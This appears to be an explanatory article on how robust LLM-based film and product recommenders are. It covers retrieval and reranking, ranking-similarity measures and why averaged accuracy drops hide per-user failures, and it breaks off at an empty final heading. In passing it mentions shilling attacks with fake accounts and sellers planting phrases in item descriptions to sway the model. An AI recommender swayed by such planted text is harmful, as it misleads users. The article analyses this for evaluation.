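# Robustness of recommenders built on large language models, and what accuracy drops fail to show

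## How a language model recommends, and how its lists are scored

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as films, products or news articles, from a catalogue too large to browse. Most recommenders learn from records of what people watched, clicked or bought to predict what each person will choose next. In the past few years developers have also begun to build recommenders around large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply. In an LLM recommender, the model generates, ranks or explains the recommended items, either alone or after an earlier program has narrowed the choice. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, list Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and systems at ByteDance and Kuaishou among those already in industrial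 use.

Robustness, loosely, is a recommender's ability to keep giving good suggestions when its inputs vary in ways that should not matter. An LLM adds many inputs that can vary, and the easiest way to find them is to follow a single request through the system.

### One film request

Suppose a subscriber to a film service, which has her viewing history in order, types "something tense for tonight, nothing gory". The whole catalogue won't fit into a prompt, so a retriever, the first stage of the system, selects a set of candidates. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (Lyu and Xia, 2026) used SASRec to cut a catalogue of 197,943 film and television titles to between 20 and 200 candidates per user. SASRec is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the identifiers of the earlier ones. It uses only the viewing history, so her request has no effect at this stage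 unless the service adds a component that turns it into a search or a filter.

The list is kept short mainly because longer lists take more time to order. In Lyu and Xia's tests, GPT-6-Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, took a median of 1.3 to 1.6 seconds per user to order 20 candidates and 6.4 to 9.0 seconds to order 200.

The service then writes a prompt. An early template, from Hou, Zhang and colleagues' *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems* (2023), contains a sentence listing the films the user has watched, a numbered list of 20 candidates, and an instruction to rank the candidates by how likely the user is to want each one next. Lyu and Xia use longer prompts, which give the title, category and up to 250 characters of description for each of the ten most recent items and every candidate. They shuffle the candidates so that the order does not reveal the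 retriever's ranking.

The language model now acts as a reranker, the stage that orders the candidates for this user. In pointwise reranking, the service asks the model separately about each film whether she will watch it next. If z₁ and z₀ are the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", the film's score is exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)), and the service sorts the films by that score. In listwise reranking, the model receives all the candidates together and either assigns a probability to each or writes out the whole order as text. The other films in the list can affect a film's listwise position but not its pointwise score.

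When the output is text, another program has to match the titles to the catalogue. Hou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, now a very old model, named a film outside the candidate list in about 3% of cases. They suggest rerunning these cases or counting them as wrong.

Many service operators also want to show users a reason for the recommendations. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to propose several candidates at once, uses a film prompt that requires one or two sentences of reasoning followed by exactly four numbered titles. Because an LLM produces text from left to right, reasoning written before the titles can influence them, while an explanation written after the list cannot.

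Finally, the subscriber answers, perhaps with "I've seen the first one, anything older?" *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange as a series of turns. At each turn, the system chooses an action based on all user inputs and system outputs so far, along with an internal state that can include a user profile and a memory. The action may be a new list, a clarifying question or a call to another program. Any mistake the system makes at turn 1 is therefore part of the information it uses at turn 2.

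### What the language model does in the system

In the request above, the LLM produces the ranking itself. In many other systems, it turns item descriptions into numerical representations, infers a user profile from reviews, or generates artificial training data, and a conventional recommender then does the ranking. Wang and colleagues call these LLM-enhanced recommenders. If the LLM only processed the film descriptions last week, there is no prompt tonight whose wording could disturb the list, but a faulty description still can.

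An agent has more freedom than either. Lin and colleagues define it as an LLM with a controller that runs it step by step, a profile module, a memory, and tools such as retrievers, rankers and search engines. In an example from *ExpWeaver* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from experience, a user lists ten films she has watched and asks for a ranking of ten more. This is an ordinary reranking prompt, except that the model may search the web before it answers, so the ranking can depend on pages that neither the user nor the service supplied.

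The boundaries are not sharp. Wang and colleagues count agents among the systems in which the LLM recommends directly, while Lin and colleagues treat them as a separate paradigm and point out that a conventional model still produces the final ranking in some of them. For robustness, which component produced the ranking and what text it received matter more than the label.

### Scoring a list against a known choice

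Researchers usually test a recommender on past behaviour. They hide the last film a user watched, ask the system for a ranking, and look for the hidden film in it. Hit rate at k (HR@k) is the share of users whose hidden film appears in the first k places, so HR@10 counts a film in first place the same as one in tenth.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives a list a higher score when relevant items are nearer the top. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) gives a general form in which each relevant item at rank r within the first k places adds 1/log₂(r + 1), and the total is divided by the highest total any ordering could reach. With a single hidden film, that highest total is 1, so the score is 1/log₂(r + 1) if the film is in the first k places. The score is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.50 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10. Under NDCG@10, it is 0 from rank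 11 onwards. Researchers then average the scores over users.

These averages are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the candidate list. A random shuffle has an expected NDCG@10 of about 0.23 with 20 candidates and 0.02 with 200. On films, Lyu and Xia report 0.307 for GPT-6-Sol with 20 candidates, the best result of any system they tried, and 0.099 with 200. The second score is lower, but it is more than four times the chance level, while the first is about 1.3 times. SASRec scored 0.096 in both cases. With 20 candidates that is worse than shuffling, because Lyu and Xia add the hidden film to the list even when SASRec had ranked it far below the top 20, and SASRec's scores then put it last.

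They also restrict the test to users whose hidden film SASRec had ranked in its top 200, which left 954 users for films. This is a sensible way to isolate the reranker, but in a live service, later stages can't recover a film that the retriever misses. Rendle therefore recommends judging a retriever by recall, the fraction of relevant items it finds, with the cut-off set at the number of candidates it passes on. The order of those candidates hardly matters if another model will reorder them.

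Rendle notes that the films a user never chose include some she would dislike and some the system ought to recommend. A list that leaves out the hidden film can therefore score zero and still be good.

### Comparing two lists with each other

Hit rate and NDCG compare a list with an answer. List stability is something else: how similar two lists for the same request are, whether or not either is accurate. Suppose the service first returns

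*Heat*, *Zodiac*, *Memento*, *Collateral*, *The Fugitive*

and then, after a trivial change to the prompt,

*Zodiac*, *Heat*, *Memento*, *Collateral*, *Insomnia*.

Jaccard similarity is the number of items the two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Here that is 4/6, or 0.67. Jaccard distance is one minus the similarity, or 0.33. Reversing the second list would not change the distance, because the measure does not depend on order.

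Kendall's tau measures only the order of items. It is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a full reversal to 1 for identical order. The four shared films form six pairs, and only *Heat* and *Zodiac* have changed places, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025), which compares rankings for a different purpose, identifies two limits of the measure. Both rankings must contain exactly the same items, which is why the calculation leaves out *The Fugitive* and *Insomnia*, and a swap at the bottom counts as much as a swap at the top.

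Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that share only some of their items. It works down the two lists together. At each depth d it takes the number of films common to the first d places of both and divides by d, a quantity that *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) terms the agreement at that depth. It then adds up the agreements with weights that shrink as d grows:

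RBO@k = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (agreement at depth d), for d = 1 to k.

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the weights shrink. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) recommends 0.9. For the two lists above, the agreements are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, and RBO@5 is 0.30. The table compares this result with that for a different second list, in which *Memento* and *Collateral* swap places instead of the top two films.

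| Measure | Top two films swapped | Third and fourth films swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard distance | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Kendall's tau (four shared films) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| RBO@5, p = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| RBO@5 as a share of its maximum | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Only RBO separates the two cases. The last row shows that two identical five-item lists score 0.41, not 1, because the sum stops at depth 5 and leaves out the remaining weight. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of visibility in AI search, describes the truncated value as a lower bound on the true one. Anyone comparing RBO figures from different studies needs to know the depth, the value of p and whether the researchers rescaled the scores.

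Ties are another difficulty, because a reranker that returns probabilities may give two films the same probability, making their order arbitrary. Corsi and Urbano (2024) show in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that RBO can differ substantially when the calculation treats ties explicitly instead of breaking them at random.

None of these measures uses the hidden film, so they may not change in step with measures that do, such as NDCG. If the hidden film is *Memento*, swapping the top two films leaves NDCG at 0.50. The lower swap reduces it to 0.43, even though RBO scores that swap as the milder change.

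### What robustness has meant for recommenders

Before language models, research on the robustness of recommenders mostly studied damaged training data. Zhang and colleagues train the same model twice, once on clean data and once on altered data, and test both versions on the same held-back records. They call the model robust if performance differs between the two versions by no more than a set tolerance, for every alteration up to a given size. They consider only training data because many conventional recommenders cannot respond to a new user or item until someone updates the model, which leaves a tester little to vary at the time of a request.

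Some damage to a recommender's data is deliberate. In a shilling attack, someone creates fake accounts whose ratings push a chosen item up or down. An attacker can also doctor the information attached to an item. Other damage is natural noise, such as an accidental click or a gift bought for a relative with different tastes. Wang and colleagues also include shifts in the data, where people's behaviour at the time of use no longer resembles the behaviour the model learned from. Researchers disagree about what else robustness covers. *RGRecSys* (2022), a testing toolkit, also covers sparse data and performance on sub-groups of users, and *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) includes sparse and unbalanced data. Zhang and colleagues leave out work that deals only with sparsity or bias.

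The usual measure is the change in hit rate or NDCG, often as a fraction of the original value. For attacks this is a poor guide, because someone promoting a single film has no need to spoil anybody's other recommendations. Researchers therefore follow the target item:

- Target-item hit rate is the share of users whose top k contains the item the attacker wants to promote. Studies usually choose an unpopular target, so the rate before the attack is close to zero and some report only the rate afterwards.
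- Prediction shift is the average change in the score the model predicts, commonly for the target item, between the clean and the attacked system.
- Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, for example getting the item into the list.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on news data, fake accounts lowered SASRec's overall NDCG@20 only from 6.50 to 6.34, which is within the spread between runs. The same measure for the target item rose by 0.083. It rose by only 0.003 with LoRec, a defence that uses an LLM to spot suspicious accounts, so the defence had a large effect that the overall score would not have shown.

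### What language adds

SASRec receives each film in a user's history as an identifier, which can be written only one way, but an LLM prompt has to put the same history into sentences. Hou and colleagues tried three versions: a plain list in viewing order, the list with an extra sentence naming the latest film, and a worked example made from the user's own earlier choices. The prompt must also list the candidates in some order, which normally makes no difference to a conventional ranker. Descriptions can be incomplete or wrong, or contain a phrase a seller added to influence the model. Wang and colleagues report that inserting particular tokens, the word fragments an LLM processes, can change a model's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. They also count the model's background knowledge as a source of noise, since it may supply false or irrelevant facts about a film. An agent also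 takes in search results, the output of its tools and the contents of its memory.

Nearly all of this can be changed at the time of the request, without retraining. A tester can change one input, hold everything else fixed and compare the two lists. This controlled change is called a perturbation, and the tester has to decide beforehand how it should affect the list. If the subscriber types "no gore, please" instead of "nothing gory", the list should stay the same, a property called invariance. If she types "nothing scary", she has changed only one word but is asking for something different, and a recommender that returns the same five films may have failed to respond to the change.

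## What a drop in accuracy measures, and what it hides

To measure how much changing the inputs harms recommendations, most researchers use the accuracy drop, which is the mean of an outcome metric such as NDCG on the unchanged inputs minus its mean on the changed ones. Wang and colleagues, whose survey covers more than 200 studies, think this is not enough for LLM recommenders because existing metrics mainly capture the outcomes of robustness failures and reveal little about how those failures arise. A failure in such a system may begin with the wording of a prompt, unstable reasoning, corrupted retrieval or an error earlier in a conversation.

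The survey offers no experiment to support this claim, and it does not describe a recommender whose accuracy held steady while its reasoning or retrieval went wrong. There are also more measures than the passage suggests. The survey itself lists several that check whether the output stays the same when the candidates change order, but it classifies them under bias instead of robustness. Still, much of the claim needs no experiment, because it follows from how researchers calculate the drop.

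### The argument

1. An accuracy drop is the difference between two averages.
2. Different users, different lists and different faults can produce the same difference.
3. Therefore a small drop does not establish that a recommender is robust, and a large drop does not locate the fault.

The first premise is a definition. If aᵢ is the score of user i's list before the change and bᵢ the score after it, the drop over n users is

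(1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/n) Σ bᵢ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ).

The right-hand side is an average of individual changes, so one user's gain can cancel another's loss. Suppose a test has two users, and rewording the prompt moves the first user's hidden film from rank 1 to rank 3 and the second user's from rank 3 to rank 1. Their NDCG scores go from 1 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 1. The mean stays at 0.75, so the drop is zero, even though the first user's list is now much worse.

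Even without any cancelling, two different lists can get the same score, because NDCG with one hidden film depends only on that film's position. If *Memento* is the hidden film, the score is 1 when it comes first and 0 when it is missing from the top ten, whatever other films are on the list.

This happens in practice, at least with conventional recommenders. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh et al. (2022) deleted one randomly chosen record from the training data, retrained the model with all other randomness fixed, and compared the two versions. Across four models, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the true next item) changed by at most 0.0009. RBO between the old and new lists was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95, and sometimes below 0.6. They attribute the reordering to training, which rewards a model for placing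 the true next item high but does little to determine the order of the other items.

The size of this instability is still hard to judge. Oh and colleagues say that two random orderings have an RBO of about 0.5. With their stated p of 0.9, however, two random orderings of 1,000 items would score about 0.01. They would score roughly 0.5 if every depth counted equally. The lists certainly changed, but the RBO figures may not be comparable with those from other studies.

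That leaves different faults. A film reaches the top ten only if the retriever selects it and the reranker then ranks it well. With one hidden film per user,

mean NDCG = (share of users whose film reaches the reranker) × (mean NDCG among those users).

If the retriever's factor is 0.5 and the reranker's is 0.4, the score is 0.20. A fault that halves either factor lowers the score to 0.10. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) separates the two cases by dividing the score by the best one that any reranker could have achieved with the same candidates. In the example, this ratio stays at 0.4 if the retriever is at fault and falls to 0.2 if the reranker is.

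The ceiling can be very low. In Wang's tests on eight datasets, retrievers that passed 100 candidates to the reranker found only 2% to 19% of the relevant items. On Amazon's film and television data the figure was 2.95%, so even a perfect reranker could not have exceeded a mean NDCG of 0.0295. The ratio improves on the raw score, but it only separates the two stages. If it falls, the cause could still be the wording of the request, the order of the candidates or a false description.

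If a change that should make no difference lowers accuracy by far more than accuracy varies between identical runs, something has failed, though the tester may not know what. A drop near zero does not show that nothing has failed.

### Accuracy, lists and intermediate steps

A tester who wants more than the drop can measure the effect of a perturbation at two other levels.

| Level | What the tester compares | What the comparison can miss |
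|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each final list with the known choice | Changes in the rest of the list |
| List stability | The two final lists with each other | Whether either list is good, and how the system produced it |
| Intermediate steps | Retrieved text, inferred preferences, tool calls or remembered constraints | Whether the difference matters to the user |

List stability often picks up changes that NDCG misses, but it still measures only the system's outputs. Suppose the film service stores the subscriber's request as "tense" and loses "nothing gory". If none of tonight's candidates is gory, she may get exactly the list she would have got anyway, with unchanged NDCG and perfect stability. The stored request is still wrong, and next week's candidates may include gory films. A process measure, which measures an intermediate step, could detect the error tonight.

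Conversely, an agent might search for "suspense films" on one run and "tense thrillers" on the next, and retrieve the same films. A strict comparison of the two queries would register a change that doesn't affect the subscriber.

Higher accuracy also does not always mean a more stable list. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) tested rerankers with shuffled candidates and found that more relevant results at the top did not necessarily come with more consistent rankings.

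Researchers studying AI agents in general have drawn similar distinctions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mean success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. It proposes running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. If one agent always completes the same half of its tasks and another completes every task on half of its attempts, both have a success rate of 50%, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. A separate score, for trajectory consistency, compares which actions the agent takes on repeated runs and in what order.

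For robustness, however, Rabanser and colleagues go back to averages. Each of their three robustness scores is the mean accuracy under a perturbation divided by the original mean accuracy, capped at 1. For the two users whose films changed places, that ratio would be a perfect 1.

### A test on film conversations

Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation*, measured both accuracy and list stability in LLM recommenders. They used ReDial, a collection of dialogues in which one person looks for a film and another makes recommendations. Its test set has 1,025 dialogues, and the catalogue has 6,924 films. They masked the recommendations the seeker had accepted, asked each system for ten titles, and counted the accepted films as the right answers.

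In the main comparison, a semantic retriever first picked 250 candidate films whose catalogue data resembled those of films the seeker liked. It penalised films that resembled ones the seeker disliked. The LLM then received the liked titles, the masked dialogue and the candidates in shuffled order. Titles from outside the candidate list earned no credit.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best NDCG@10, at 0.1497. EASE, a conventional model that learns from records of which films people liked, scored 0.0939 on the same candidates. Three other proprietary LLMs also beat EASE by a statistically significant margin. None of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched EASE, not even one that Kapetanovic and colleagues had trained for the task.

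These scores depended heavily on the set-up. When the prompt had no candidate list and any correct title in the catalogue counted, Opus scored 0.2925. Listing the entire catalogue in the prompt raised the proprietary models' scores by 57% to 89% compared with listing 250 candidates. Every open-weight model did worse with 500 candidates than with 250. A longer list is more likely to include the right films, but it also lengthens the prompt and adds wrong answers. The experiment does not separate these effects.

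Next, they changed the retriever and kept the number of candidates at 250.

| Measure | Semantic retriever | EASE as retriever | SASRec as retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted films among the candidates | 28.8% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Best attainable NDCG@10 | 0.3165 | 0.5222 | 0.5423 |
| NDCG@10 with Claude Opus 4.6 as reranker | 0.1497 | 0.2277 | 0.2119 |
| NDCG@10 with Llama-3.3-70B as reranker | 0.0770 | 0.1223 | 0.1180 |

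Replacing the semantic retriever with EASE raised NDCG by 52% for Opus and by 59% for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A large drop in NDCG can come from changing either the retriever or the language model, and the score alone doesn't show which one changed. A service that ran Opus on EASE's candidates would score 0.228. Switching to the semantic retriever would lower that to 0.150, and keeping EASE but switching to Llama would lower it to 0.122.

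SASRec had the best recall, finding the most accepted films, but both LLMs produced better lists from EASE's candidates. Opus achieved 44% of the best attainable score with EASE and 39% with SASRec. The mix of films that SASRec selected may have been harder to rank, or may have suited these LLMs less well. Distinguishing between such explanations would require an experiment that isolates each stage.

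In the stability test, Kapetanovic and colleagues kept the inputs fixed and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly an LLM chooses each token. For 30 of the prompts, they generated 20 lists per prompt at each temperature. The temperatures ranged from 0 to 2.0, except for Anthropic's models, which allow no more than 1.0. Besides NDCG, they recorded the Jaccard distance between top-ten lists and the position disagreement, which is the share of ranks at which two lists have different films.

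Between temperatures 0 and 1.0, Opus's mean NDCG changed little while its Jaccard distance rose from 0.090 to 0.124. Two ten-film lists that differ in m films share 10 − m of 10 + m distinct films, so their distance is 2m/(10 + m). The distance therefore rose from the equivalent of roughly 0.5 replaced films to roughly 0.7, though the conversion is approximate because these are averages over many pairs of lists. Raising the temperature replaced about one more film in every five comparisons, which few subscribers would notice. The order of the films was less stable, with position disagreement rising from 27% to 35%.

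Most of that variation was already present between runs at temperature 0 with the same input and settings. The variation between runs on an identical input is called the noise floor. A tester who reworded a prompt once and saw the recommendations change by an average of half a film would have no reason to attribute the change to the wording.

With Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy did fall as the recommendations became less repeatable. At temperature 0 the model was almost perfectly repeatable, with a distance of 0.023. At 2.0 the distance was 0.760, meaning that about six films in ten differed between runs, and NDCG had fallen from 0.075 to 0.049. The two models' figures are not directly comparable because Opus was not tested at 2.0.

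The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that mean NDCG can stay flat while lists change. In the clearest example, the lists changed only slightly. Thirty prompts are too few to rule out a small change in NDCG, and all of them come from one film dataset. Because Kapetanovic and colleagues did not measure reasoning or memory, their results cannot confirm the survey's broader claim that existing metrics miss failures in the process.

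### The objection that users see only outcomes

Someone who runs a film service might argue that if a subscriber's list is as good after the change as before, differences inside the system interest only engineers, since she never sees the search query or the stored preferences. A test that penalised harmless variation could even push developers towards rigid systems that return the same ten films to everyone who types "thriller".

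The objection is right that some variation is harmless. Replacing one list of thrillers with an equally good one harms nobody, and users don't need protection from an intermediate change that never affects any list. But this is a weak reason to rely on the accuracy drop, which doesn't measure what the subscriber experiences. She sees all ten films on her own list, and perhaps a second list when she reloads the page. The drop tracks the position of only one film per person and averages the results across users.

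A drop in accuracy also covers only the requests in the test. Losing the words "nothing gory" does no harm until the candidate items change. Researchers have to test by experiment whether faults of this kind predict later failures. If a process measure predicted none, the objector would be right to ignore it.

Oh and colleagues answer a version of the same objection with a medical example. If deleting one unrelated patient's record changes the treatment a system recommends, perhaps nobody should follow the recommendation. This argument is persuasive for treatments but much less so for films, where several choices may be equally good. They also suggest preferring the more stable of two equally accurate models, which makes sense in either setting.

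When the scores fall, the operator also has to decide whether to start repairs with the retriever, the prompt or the memory, which the subscriber does not.

### Scoring each user and the worst cases

One way to reveal the damage that averaging hides is to keep the accuracy metric but summarise its changes differently. For question answering, *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) calculates the change in the model's chance of answering each question correctly, Δᵢ, and reports two summaries. Instability is the mean of |Δᵢ|, so gains and losses no longer cancel. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses. For the two film users, the mean change was zero, but the instability would be 0.5.

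The experiment placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of questions from four benchmarks. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
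| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1's mean accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by almost 20 points. Gemini improved overall but lost more than 20 points on its worst tenth. These results show that, at least in question answering, gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others in the mean. The effect varies by model, and GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of those tested without reasoning.

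These scores need many repeated runs because chance alone makes some answers differ between runs. Taking absolute values makes every such difference look like instability, and picking out the worst tenth selects the questions where chance differences were largest. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor by repeatedly drawing simulated "before" and "after" groups from the answers given without added text, then subtract it from the scores. They collected 40 answers per question: 20 without added text and 2 for each of ten added texts. The same design on ReDial's test dialogues would require 41,000 rankings. Reusing a fixed set of fragile examples would not reduce the testing much, because on MMLU-Pro the changes for individual questions had an average correlation of zero between models.

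Recommenders pose a further difficulty because their accuracy can already be zero for many users before any perturbation. With 250 semantic candidates, Opus placed at least one accepted film in its top ten in only 27% of the ReDial dialogues. In the other 73%, NDCG was already zero and could not fall, whatever a perturbation did to the list. A per-user accuracy score would therefore show those users as stable unless the perturbation moved an accepted film into the top ten. Zhang and colleagues warn of the same floor effect for GPT-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark where its initial accuracy was 3.8%.

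Checks may matter most for users who already receive poor lists. When Oh and colleagues altered a training record chosen to cause as much disruption as possible, lists changed more for users whose recommendations had low accuracy than for those whose recommendations had high accuracy. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) argues more generally for reporting how a recommender's benefits are spread across users and groups, because that spread can change while the total stays the same.

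*Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) defines robustness as effectiveness for the worst-off user. Many possible users could make the same request, each wanting different items from the relevant set. The worst-off user wants only the relevant item ranked lowest, so the method first compares two rankings by the position of their lowest relevant item. This is informative when a test has many relevant items per request. When the only relevant item is a single hidden film, the method can compare only that film's rank.

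Diaz and colleagues place every relevant item that the system failed to return at the bottom of the catalogue. This is a reasonable penalty, but it doesn't distinguish between causes. Suppose a subscriber is in the worst tenth because *Memento* has disappeared from her list. The retriever may have missed it, or the reranker may have left it out after a wrong description labelled it a comedy. The film goes to the bottom in both cases, and any score based only on the final list has the same limit. With a per-user score, unlike an average, the operator can identify whose request to examine, but still has to open the record of that request to find out what went wrong.

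## Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

Several people write parts of the prompt for a film recommender. The subscriber types what she wants, a developer writes the instructions around it, and someone else writes the film descriptions. If any of them had worded the same thing differently, the language model might have returned different films. A changed list is not always a fault, though, because some changes of wording also change what the subscriber is asking for.

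### Which changes should leave the list alone

| Change | Example | Expected effect on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Nothing gory" becomes "no gore, please" | None |
| Formatting change | The prompt numbers the candidates from 0 instead of 1 | None |
| Added instruction | "Put the least-known films first" | The order follows the instruction |
| New fact | "My seven-year-old is watching too" | The list changes as far as the fact bears on the choice |

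Paraphrasing or reformatting a prompt tests whether the recommender's behaviour stays the same (invariance), while adding instructions or new facts tests whether its behaviour changes when the user's needs or the evidence change (responsiveness).

Some instructions, such as "think step by step", change the model's method but not what the subscriber wants, so a different list may simply result from a better or worse method.

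It is sometimes unclear whether two prompts are paraphrases. "Films I might like" leaves room for a few risky picks, while "the best films for me" asks for the safest choices and could also mean the most acclaimed films. A subscriber could reasonably expect the two lists to overlap without being identical, but a test with one hidden film would treat the requests as paraphrases. Test designers can ask several people whether they would expect the same list from both requests, and leave the pair out of an invariance test if they disagree.

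The right response to a stated age or gender is even harder to determine, because it depends on what other information the prompt contains. If a new subscriber has no viewing history, her age group is weak evidence about her tastes, but it may be the only evidence available. If the prompt already lists 25 films she enjoyed, her gender adds little, and shifting the recommendations towards what other women watch may make them fit her less well. Accuracy scores can't settle whether a service should use age or gender at all, because that is partly a question of fairness.

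### Why equivalent wordings give different probabilities

At each step, an LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a score z and turns the scores into probabilities, with P(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σ exp(z). It calculates these scores from the exact sequence of tokens in the prompt, so "nothing gory" and "no gore" are different inputs even though they mean the same thing. Training rewards the model for predicting the text that followed each sequence, which doesn't require it to produce the same scores for two sentences with the same meaning.

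A rewording changes the order of two films in the list only if it shifts their scores by more than the margin between them. If each title is treated as a single token, the margin is the difference between the films' logits, zₐ − z_b, which equals the logarithm of P(a)/P(b). If *Zodiac* has a probability of 0.30 for first place and *Memento* 0.28, the margin is 0.07, and a rewording that shifts it by 0.1 in *Memento*'s favour reverses the order. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10, the margin is 1.79, and the same shift leaves the order the subscriber sees unchanged.

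Calculus gives an estimate of the shift. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. If m(x) is the margin for a prompt with representation x, and a synonym changes the representation by a small amount δ, then

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ.

The gradient ∇m(x) measures how fast the margin changes in each direction. A synonym with a very similar vector can still reverse the order of two films if it moves the prompt in a direction where the margin changes quickly. The gradient-based estimate becomes unreliable for longer rewordings, which also change the number and position of the tokens.

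Words also act in combination. Let f be the score of a gory film with various words present in the prompt. The interaction between "nothing" and "gory" is

f(both) − f("nothing" only) − f("gory" only) + f(neither).

Suppose the film scores 2 when the prompt contains neither "nothing" nor "gory", 2 with "nothing" alone, 3 with "gory" alone and 1 with both. Together the words lower the score, although neither does so alone, and their interaction is 1 − 2 − 3 + 2 = −2. A paraphrase replaces them with "no" and "gore", whose joint effect may be weaker.

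When a model writes its list as text, a small difference can grow, because a different film in first place can change everything after it.

On this account, wording should matter most when the model is uncertain. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kweon and colleagues (2025) that used film and grocery data. Small changes to the prompt caused large changes in the output, and rankings were less accurate when the model's probabilities were more evenly spread. The experiments below compare only prompts and outputs, so they measure the effect of wording but do not trace it through the model.

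### Prompting strategies and accuracy

Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, compared 23 prompt types using 12 LLMs and eight datasets, which covered Yelp businesses, news, recipes, and five categories of Amazon products. From each dataset they drew 100 users with short histories and 100 with long ones, for a total of 1,600. For each user, the model ranked ten candidates: the user's most recent item and nine that the user had not chosen. The score was NDCG@3, which averages 0.21 when the ten candidates are in random order.

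Most of these prompts differ in strategy, not just in wording. The Rephrase prompt tells the model to rewrite and expand the task before answering. Step-Back tells it to consider the principles behind the question, and ReAct makes it alternate between written observations, thoughts and actions as it examines the candidates. The main experiment compared 20 such prompts with a plain baseline on five inexpensive models. The table gives NDCG@3 for seven of the prompts on three of the models.

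| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 0.458 | 0.439 | 0.432 |
| ReAct | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.369 |
| Rephrase | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.445 |
| Step-Back | 0.476 | 0.481 | 0.460 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.458 | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| Whole prompt given twice | 0.428 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| "You are Frederick" added | 0.448 | 0.437 | 0.426 |

ReAct, Rephrase and Step-Back beat the baseline in a statistical analysis that pooled the five models and allowed for differences between users. The step-by-step prompt, which often helps in other language tasks, made no significant difference for any of the five models. These results are useful to a developer choosing a prompt, but they are little evidence about robustness, since a strategy that makes the model do different work should be able to change the ranking.

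A few of the prompts come closer to testing robustness because they add nothing relevant to the task. Giving the whole prompt twice raised accuracy on Llama and lowered it on both GPT models, and all three changes were statistically significant. Telling the model that its name is Frederick lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 0.010, which was also significant.

Another prompt put the user's history in the system message, the part of the input that normally holds the developer's standing instructions. On GPT-4.1-mini, the overall score fell from 0.458 to 0.452, not a significant change, but NDCG@3 rose from 0.512 to 0.544 on Yelp and fell from 0.262 to 0.226 on news. Gains and losses may again have cancelled in the average, but the evidence is weak because Kusano and colleagues compared 20 prompts on eight datasets, and some of those 160 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

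They also tried more capable models, with only 160 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.621 with the plain prompt and between 0.609 and 0.628 with the three successful strategies, so elaborate prompts helped it little or not at all. Turning on its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, lowered the score to 0.555. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 0.612 at about three times the cost of Claude with the plain prompt. The smaller o3-mini gained nothing from Rephrase or Step-Back, and OpenAI's filters blocked all of its ReAct prompts as policy violations.

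The standard error of a mean over 160 users can be as large as 0.04, so many of these differences may be noise. The models are also old. The safest conclusion is that extra reasoning did not reliably improve recommendations in 2025.

### When the prompt breaks the output

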